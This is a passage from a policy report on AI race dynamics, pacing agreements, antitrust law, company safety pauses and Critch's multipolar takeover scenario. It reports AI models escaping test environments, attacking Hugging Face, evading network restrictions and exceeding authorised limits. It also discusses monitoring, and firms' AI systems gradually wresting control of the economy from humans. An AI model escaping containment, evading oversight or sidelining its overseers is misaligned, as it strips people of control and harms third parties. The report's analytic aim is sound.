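| Companies choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule in the last row is close to a halt in capability research. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, no matter how slowly the companies develop their systems. By the end, the companies have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start.

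Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is most of the reduction a common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality alone lowers it to 33 per cent. Both reductions are large because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger effectively gives triple weight to every advantage of speed, including its chance of the prize.

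Restraint by one company lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single company cuts its research to the common rule's limit of 0.06 per cent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction if all three were bound by the limit. If one company cuts to 10 per cent instead, the chance falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do.

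Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful for some levels of danger, mainly because their firms can respond to each other. Gan's companies each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can make its restraint depend on a rival's. Gan's result therefore applies better to companies that can't monitor one another than to those that can.

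Gan also finds that open source could slow the companies as much as a common rule, because in its ideal form it removes both of their reasons to race. Every company publishes its findings about capabilities at once, and all of them work from the same frontier, so no company can get ahead by hurrying. Each company's research also moves the whole industry forward, so the company bears all the danger it adds, in proportion to the time it saves.

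Real open-source releases fall well short of this. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, and one that holds back its best work has a private reason to race. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the figures don't include the harm that criminals could do with the same findings. Fudenberg and Koh recommend letting rivals know how capable a system is. This would avoid some of these problems, because it needn't reveal how to build the system.

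### How much the results depend on the inputs

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real companies will do or how dangerous AI is. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the chance of catastrophe under strict regulation is 40 per cent. Gan treats this as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from this assumption, as Gan acknowledges.

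If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then accounts for less of the gain than the hazard externality does. Its share, averaged over the two orders in which Gan can remove these forces, falls from 65 per cent in the baseline to 44 per cent.

The exercise doesn't work if the estimated danger is below about 12 per cent, because earlier arrival and companies' disregard for rivals' losses are then enough to push them past a 50 per cent research share, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the danger is 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates aren't based on full-speed development, so Gan expects the figure for a race to be higher, but a reader who accepts the survey figures unadjusted can't use the baseline.

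A similar problem arises if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes companies settle on a 50 per cent share. If Gan keeps the original contest instead, companies choose the maximum share of 95 per cent. A slower takeoff changes little. When the race takes 36 months, the common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 per cent.

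The number of companies matters more. Two companies race with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, and four or five race with an 81 per cent chance. Each company in these comparisons has its own computing power, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide a fixed total.

The benefit of any slowdown depends on what safety research achieves in the extra time. In Gan's model, if that research achieved nothing, a delay would only prolong the period of danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold keeps rising whatever the companies do. If researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by studying them, a pause before such systems exist would achieve less than either paper suggests.

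Gan's common rule also maximises only the companies' joint expected value. It leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. These omissions have opposite effects on the best duration, so 69 months could be too long or too short for the public.

### What the agreements of 2026 cover

In July 2026, more than 1,300 people signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its title describes them as employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing AI development. They referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). This is the same dilemma as in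 the models, but the statement doesn't commit any company to a slower pace.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, his two main reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

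Amodei's first step is to place independent evaluators such as METR inside each company, with access like an employee's. His second is for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and his third is global cooperation, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. The first step could make the second more stable because, as Fudenberg and Koh argue, companies are less tempted to race in secret if others will soon find out.

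Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, although Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says they endorsed "variations" of the proposal. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Those two commitments cover monitoring and leave both companies free to choose their own speed.

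On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

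The signatories have since agreed on some dates, though none concerns the speed of development. After a meeting with them on 3 December, the White House said they would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim for their board committees to have met to review compliance.

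Gan applies the three-company model to the Accord and finds that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed. Audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

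The 53.6 per cent estimate is probably too pessimistic about audits. In that scenario, the racing companies put all their remaining computing power into research and serve no customers, because Gan's model gives them no income from customers during takeoff. Real companies that have to pay their bills couldn't respond to safety requirements this way.

The United States and China are discussing AI with each other in separate talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before a summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents,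 but he did not list limiting the speed of AI development as an aim.

At the summit on 19 November, the United States and China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that President Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, and three days before the summit his government had tightened limits on remote access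 to advanced chips.

| | Does it limit speed? | Can others verify it? | Does it bind every rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | No, it asks for tools that would make pacing possible | There is no commitment to verify | No |
| Amodei's proposal | The second step would, if companies agreed on limits | Partly, through evaluators inside companies | No, unless the third step succeeds |
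| White House Accord | No | Auditors check safety controls, but companies needn't publish the results | No, six companies take part voluntarily |
| US–China dialogue | No | The stated aims include an incident channel but no inspections | No, and it sets no rule for companies |

Amodei's proposal comes closest to what would help, according to the models, but companies have so far taken up only the part that each can carry out alone. The Accord could still be useful later, because a company that already has outside auditors could more easily prove that it was obeying a speed limit, if one were ever agreed. The US–China incident channel might also help by making it less likely that either government mistakes an accident for a sign that the other is racing.

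### Would a slowdown break antitrust law?

Holland & Knight warn that courts could find that a pacing agreement violates the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection.

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers, as Huamani reported. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the public exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. In their view, competition keeps each company accountable for its own safety, and a private agreement among the largest ones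 would weaken that accountability.

Competition can protect customers from faults they can see and avoid by switching companies, but a subscriber who leaves one company is still exposed to a catastrophe at any of the others. A slower race could therefore benefit subscribers, even though they would wait longer for a better chatbot. Gan argues that the law should treat agreements on safety standards or research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

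Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked for an antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as saying that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought existing law was sufficient and offered to meet any leading developer with concerns.

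Their reassurance covers some kinds of cooperation better than others. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. That question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

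The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe might avoid part of the problem, because each firm decides for itself after watching the other. But it works best when rivals know about each other's unreleased systems, and Mondaq advises companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information. An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict by reporting only whether a company had passed an agreed level of capability, without saying how or when it planned to sell the system. A legal speed limit would go further, since companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

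### Would it protect the leading companies?

A legal limit would still face the criticism that it mainly helps the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Rules that only large companies can afford to follow keep out newcomers, and slower progress gives today's leaders longer to profit from the systems they already have. The companies asking for the exemption would also help write the standards. They would make much the same request whether they sincerely feared a catastrophe or wanted fewer competitors, so outsiders can't judge their motives from the request alone.

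Whether a limit protects the leaders depends on what it restricts. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits near the safety threshold while its rival races to catch up, so restraint erodes the lead. A cap on system capability would work in much the same way, because it would bind the leaders first and let smaller companies keep developing until they reached it. Gan's common rule gives every company the same research share and preserves their starting order. A licence with a high fixed cost would be worse for newcomers than either, since a small company would pay as much as a large one.

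Supporters of a limit can't entirely dismiss the objection that it protects incumbents, because having fewer competitors may make a race safer. In Gan's baseline, going from three companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. A regulator who believed those numbers might want to keep new competitors out. But a common rule for all three companies lowers the chance to 5.8 per cent without removing any of them, so a government able to enforce one would have little reason to protect incumbents for safety's sake.

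## What do people and companies do under competitive pressure?

In an online experiment based on the race models, people often chose a risky way to get ahead, and they tended to copy a rival who did. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. AI companies have made some safety promises depend on what competitors do, but they have also stopped training runs and withheld models without waiting for competitors to do the same.

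### A race for two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants as rival companies. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

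Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the pair's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. So only pairs in the two riskier groups would have earned more if both had always chosen Safe rather than Unsafe.

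Even in the riskiest group, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe, because a single Unsafe choice could beat a rival who never made one. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one Unsafe choice carried a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The player who made it had an expected payoff of 99 units, compared with about 9 for the rival.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often each player chose Unsafe, but it did not.

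People in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, but the lower risk may not be the only reason. This group took part later, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. Such patterns are more likely than confirmed predictions to be due to chance. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

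The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. Among players whose own last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.61). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the odds were about 2.7 times as high, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

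Another analysis, which the researchers specified in advance to test risk attitudes, accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. In this analysis, the odds increase by a factor of only about 1.3, and the increase is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Some of what looks like copying from one round to the next may therefore be a lasting habit that a pair formed early on.

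The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player one step further ahead had about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead taking more risk. Across all situations, position had no clear effect.

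The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to take risks. A player who expected to lose could not suffer a setback, so Unsafe was worth 1.4 units more. A company losing a real race could still suffer a setback if its system caused an accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the game. In the model, players who always choose Unsafe do best when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it is to start with Safe and then copy. The model roughly reproduces the real players' behavior, but the researchers chose its strategies after seeing the data and fitted it to the same data, so the match isn't an independent test of the model.

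### From players to companies

The finding most relevant to companies is that players seemed to copy each other, because the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model lasts only if each firm reacts when the other speeds up. Copying could also spread caution, since a rival's Safe choice made a player more likely to choose Safe. But players saw each other's choices, progress and risk after every round. Companies often can't see what a rival is training, so they may react to rumours or assume the worst.

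Other differences make it hard to say whether companies would take more or fewer risks than the players. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, but much of the harm from an AI accident may fall on others, which gives a company less reason to be careful. On the other hand, companies have reputations to protect and can be sued, while the players were anonymous. The stakes in the game were also much lower, since players could earn a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes.

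Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't vary the competition in their experiment. Every player faced one rival under the same rules, and only the size of the risk changed. Players might have chosen Unsafe often even without a rival, because it paid more in every round. Researchers could test this by having some people develop alone for the same prize and comparing them with the pairs.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

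In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a new clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the level of risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

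Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but there is a reasonable argument for it. If criminals can already get help from a rival's unprotected system, restricting a second system prevents little additional harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents in which a company loses control of its own system, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make those accidents less harmful.

OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework in September 2026. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, applied the framework to a new model and linked to the announcement that contains the clause. But OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would revise the framework (OpenAI, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*; Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It is unclear whether the clause has survived since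 1 September. If OpenAI ever uses it, outsiders should find out, because the company promised to announce any adjustment.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to doing the latter on its own.

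Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a competitive reason for the change: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

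This is close to the reasoning in the race models, but Anthropic was preparing for a situation that, by its own account, had not yet arisen. It had also been able to introduce its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet some of the stricter requirements by itself. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", a problem that even a company with no rivals would have faced.

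The original promise was also less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic insider's personal views, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy specifically said that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers made no similar ones.

The July 2026 version still contains some promises that depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

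| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
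| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | It would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first promise resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who acts safely only when its lead is large enough. The second is a form of conditional cooperation. The last row is the dangerous case in most race models, and Anthropic has kept its freedom to continue in that case. Since OpenAI's clause also depends on what other developers release, one careless competitor could give both companies grounds to relax their standards.

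Companies have also copied one another's precautions. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top". But adopting a similar document is cheap compared with delaying a product, so the spread of these policies is weak evidence of what companies would do when safety is expensive.

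### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI has provided the most detailed account of an expensive safety decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the decision followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models also broke into four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some work resumed sooner under tighter controls, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

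On 7 August, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July attack. The company was responding both to that attack and to early evidence that Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks with little human guidance. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

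OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If monitored work took up a quarter of a company's computing power, the monitoring would use another 5 per cent of the total. The extra computing is an alignment tax in Leike's sense, although it applies mainly to training and internal use.

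The pause didn't delay Astra for long. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the level of cyber capability the company calls Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with additional safeguards, AFP reported.

A second interruption followed on 20 September, when a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

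OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. OpenAI gave up possible sales from a nearly ready model, but it hasn't disclosed how much it expected to earn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that it held the model back and acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases.

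Anthropic wrote in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to a September report by ETV Bharat. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

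These decisions show that developers sometimes stop alone despite competition. Anthropic's pause is especially informative because it came six months after the company dropped its pledge. Although companies may break or revise pledges under pressure, they may also pause without one.

But the pauses were short. OpenAI's two lasted 25 days in total. In Gan's baseline, a company that is delayed by a month loses about 2.75 per cent of what is at stake, so it would lose about 2.3 per cent if it stopped all work for 25 days. OpenAI probably lost less by this measure, because much of its research continued. A company that accepts such a loss might still refuse the delay of a year or more recommended under some of the models.

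It is also uncertain whether the caution will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for the future. In her view, pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. Axios named market pressure as one factor that would decide how long such efforts continue. It also reported that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its heads of ethics and safety systems.

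### What did competition cause?

AI companies have made decisions in both directions, but we can't tell how strongly competition influenced any of them, because we can't observe what the same company would have done without rivals. Comparing companies doesn't solve this problem, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have strong competitors and differ in many other ways. Comparing one company at two dates is also difficult, because its models became more dangerous while the competition changed.

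Companies' explanations for their decisions are useful but may be incomplete. A company that wants to weaken a promise benefits from blaming its rivals, because the decision then looks forced. Citing safety similarly benefits a company that withholds a model, even if the model also had commercial problems. A model that exceeds its authorised limits, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, is both unsafe and a poor product for businesses that have to trust it with their accounts, so OpenAI could have shelved it to protect the public, its customers or its own sales.

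Several other pressures in the same months could have made a company more careful, even if competition was pushing it the other way. The summer's incidents harmed other companies and attracted public attention, so stopping some work may have protected OpenAI's and Anthropic's reputations as well as reducing the danger. New legal requirements in California and the European Union were another influence, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its safety practices correspond to them. The White House Accord added voluntary commitments in September.

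A pause after an accident doesn't show that competition is harmless either, because competition may have contributed to the accident. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It may have left these gaps because it was hurrying to stay ahead, or its staff may have misjudged where the danger was, which could also have happened at a lab that wasn't hurrying.

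Competition can also encourage caution, especially when companies compete for staff. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi, discusses an essay in which Amodei described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei wrote that after a few did so, other companies became much more interested in those practices. Zvi liked the idea but worried that candidates might name such practices partly because they thought Anthropic wanted to hear it.

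Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi agreed that the company sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing, but added that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He also objected that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build advanced AI itself. If he is right, a company could improve its rivals' safety practices and still leave the world with less time to prepare.

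Some effects of competitive pressure may also be missing from the public record. A company usually announces a pause or a change of policy, but it has little reason to announce that it tested a model for two weeks when it could have taken six. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* does mention reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews after GPT-4, which is what we would expect from the race models. But better tools can also shorten a review, and OpenAI was adding automated tests at about that time, so the shorter reviews didn't necessarily find fewer faults.

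Better evidence would come from records of testing time and safety spending for many releases. Suppose a company tests its models for 60 days on average, but only 40 when a rival has just released something better. Competition might have shortened the tests, or the company might respond to rivals with minor updates that need less testing. Researchers would have to compare releases of similar size and danger, and check whether the shorter tests missed more faults.

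Outside assessors may soon be able to collect some of this information. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company, studying among other things whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding from its published reports merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, so details about schedules and budgets could remain secret.

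## If every system served its owner, would competition still erode human control?

Suppose researchers solved single-single alignment, so that every AI system did what its owner wanted. Developers would no longer gain by selling unfaithful systems, but the owners would still compete. Critch believes people could lose control of the economy even if AI systems came close to this ideal. Christiano and Carl Shulman, who researches long-term risks from AI, disagreed with him in 2021 in the comments on his post. Much of their dispute depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a competitor back once or slows its growth every year.

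### The production web

Critch's main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with technology companies selling software that can manage other firms. The software reads a firm's accounts and messages, recommends profitable decisions and eventually directs the staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with each other and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of its workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

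For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The firms abandon human-run banks, which are too slow, so regulators lose the records they used for audits. Courts that look for harm to consumers can't find any. To keep pace with rivals, the boards have given up slow meetings with their automated chief executives, and directors can no longer tell whether their company serves people or merely appeases them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut down the firms' well-defended facilities. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until nobody can survive.

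Critch tells several versions of the story, and people lose control in all of them. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep their customers, and countries with strict rules either relax them or decline in importance. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency transform the economy in about two years.

Critch therefore calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. A feedback loop usually keeps such a process going. In this story the loop is competition, because a firm that slows down loses business to firms that don't. Critch thinks it may be necessary both to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside and to reduce the competitive pressure.

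The different versions show that the ending doesn't have to depend on who automates first, but not that the ending is likely, because in every version the owners eventually lose the ability to redirect their own firms.

### Where do the profits go?

Christiano asked why that would happen, since a firm that faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as any other. It could then hand its gains to the shareholders, who could spend them on whatever they valued. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and reinvest so much, but it doesn't determine what people do with the proceeds. If drinking water ran short, an aligned firm would work as hard to secure it as it had worked to build factories. An aligned chief executive that saw a disaster coming would discuss it openly with the board.

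He concluded that the firms in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. Critch's own text supports this reading, since it describes the firms' real objectives as opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices in the software's early days. A system like that serves its owners only while productivity happens to be good for them.

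Another participant doubted that firms serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI system told to maximise the share price might do the same. It would be obeying an instruction that its principals might regret, not doing what they want.

Critch answered that boards might give such instructions knowingly, because their rivals are speeding up. In his account, firms manage to agree on simple aims such as producing more, but not on complicated ones such as protecting human values. He sees the gradual loss of human influence that follows, with each board's consent, as a failure of bargaining.

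This explains why a board would accept less oversight, but not why it couldn't collect its profits later. A board that has given up weekly meetings can still demand a dividend. If the system refuses to pay, it is misaligned, as Christiano said. If the board never asks, because paying dividends would let rivals get ahead, Critch's scenario can continue even with a loyal system. How long it can continue depends on how much paying a dividend would set the firm back.

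Christiano's reply also applies only to owners. When Critch said that many workers already feel used by their employers, Christiano answered that the economy serves some people better than others, which is a different problem from firms failing their shareholders. The difference matters more if AI systems do nearly all the work. Someone with no shares and no useful labour to sell would then depend on taxes, charity or political power, even if every system were loyal to its owner.

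### Do small shortfalls multiply?

Critch warned Christiano that small shortfalls in alignment add up. His argument depends on repeated multiplication. One raised to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the same power is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

This multiplication gives the chance of survival if each decision has a 99.99 per cent chance of being safe, the failures are independent, nobody corrects them and a single failure is fatal. At these odds, about 100 decisions in a million would go wrong. If each were a bad contract, the firm would lose some money but survive.

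Correcting failures greatly changes the result. If people catch and repair 99 per cent of the failures in time, the chance that none gets through is about 37 per cent, and it rises to about 90 per cent if they catch 99.9 per cent.

Failures may not be independent either, because a million copies of the same system probably have the same faults. If the only danger is a 1 in 10,000 chance that their shared design contains a fatal fault, they are 99.99 per cent likely to be safe no matter how many decisions they make. But if the fault exists, it could appear everywhere at once, and other copies might be bad at detecting it.

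Alignment can also be modelled as a level that drifts down and is pushed back up. Suppose each round of decisions removes 0.01 per cent of a system's remaining alignment, and the owners then restore a fixed share of the gap between that level and full alignment. If they restore 1 per cent of the gap each time, alignment settles at 99 per cent. If they restore 0.1 per cent, it settles at 91 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent, it settles at 50 per cent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate where Critch's argument is right. A board that stops meeting weakens the correction, so even a very slow drift can eventually matter.

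A system that is aligned well enough might also try to find and correct its own errors. Critch acknowledged this possibility, but he doubted that many systems would be close enough to full alignment.

Small shortfalls in alignment could also matter if they lead AI systems into conflict with each other. One participant imagined two AI systems that each give 90 per cent of their weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. If the only stable outcome between them is an all-out struggle for resources, they could make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is mostly aligned. The participant doubted that very capable systems would get into this position, because systems that bargain badly should also be worse at acquiring resources.

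### Would governments step in?

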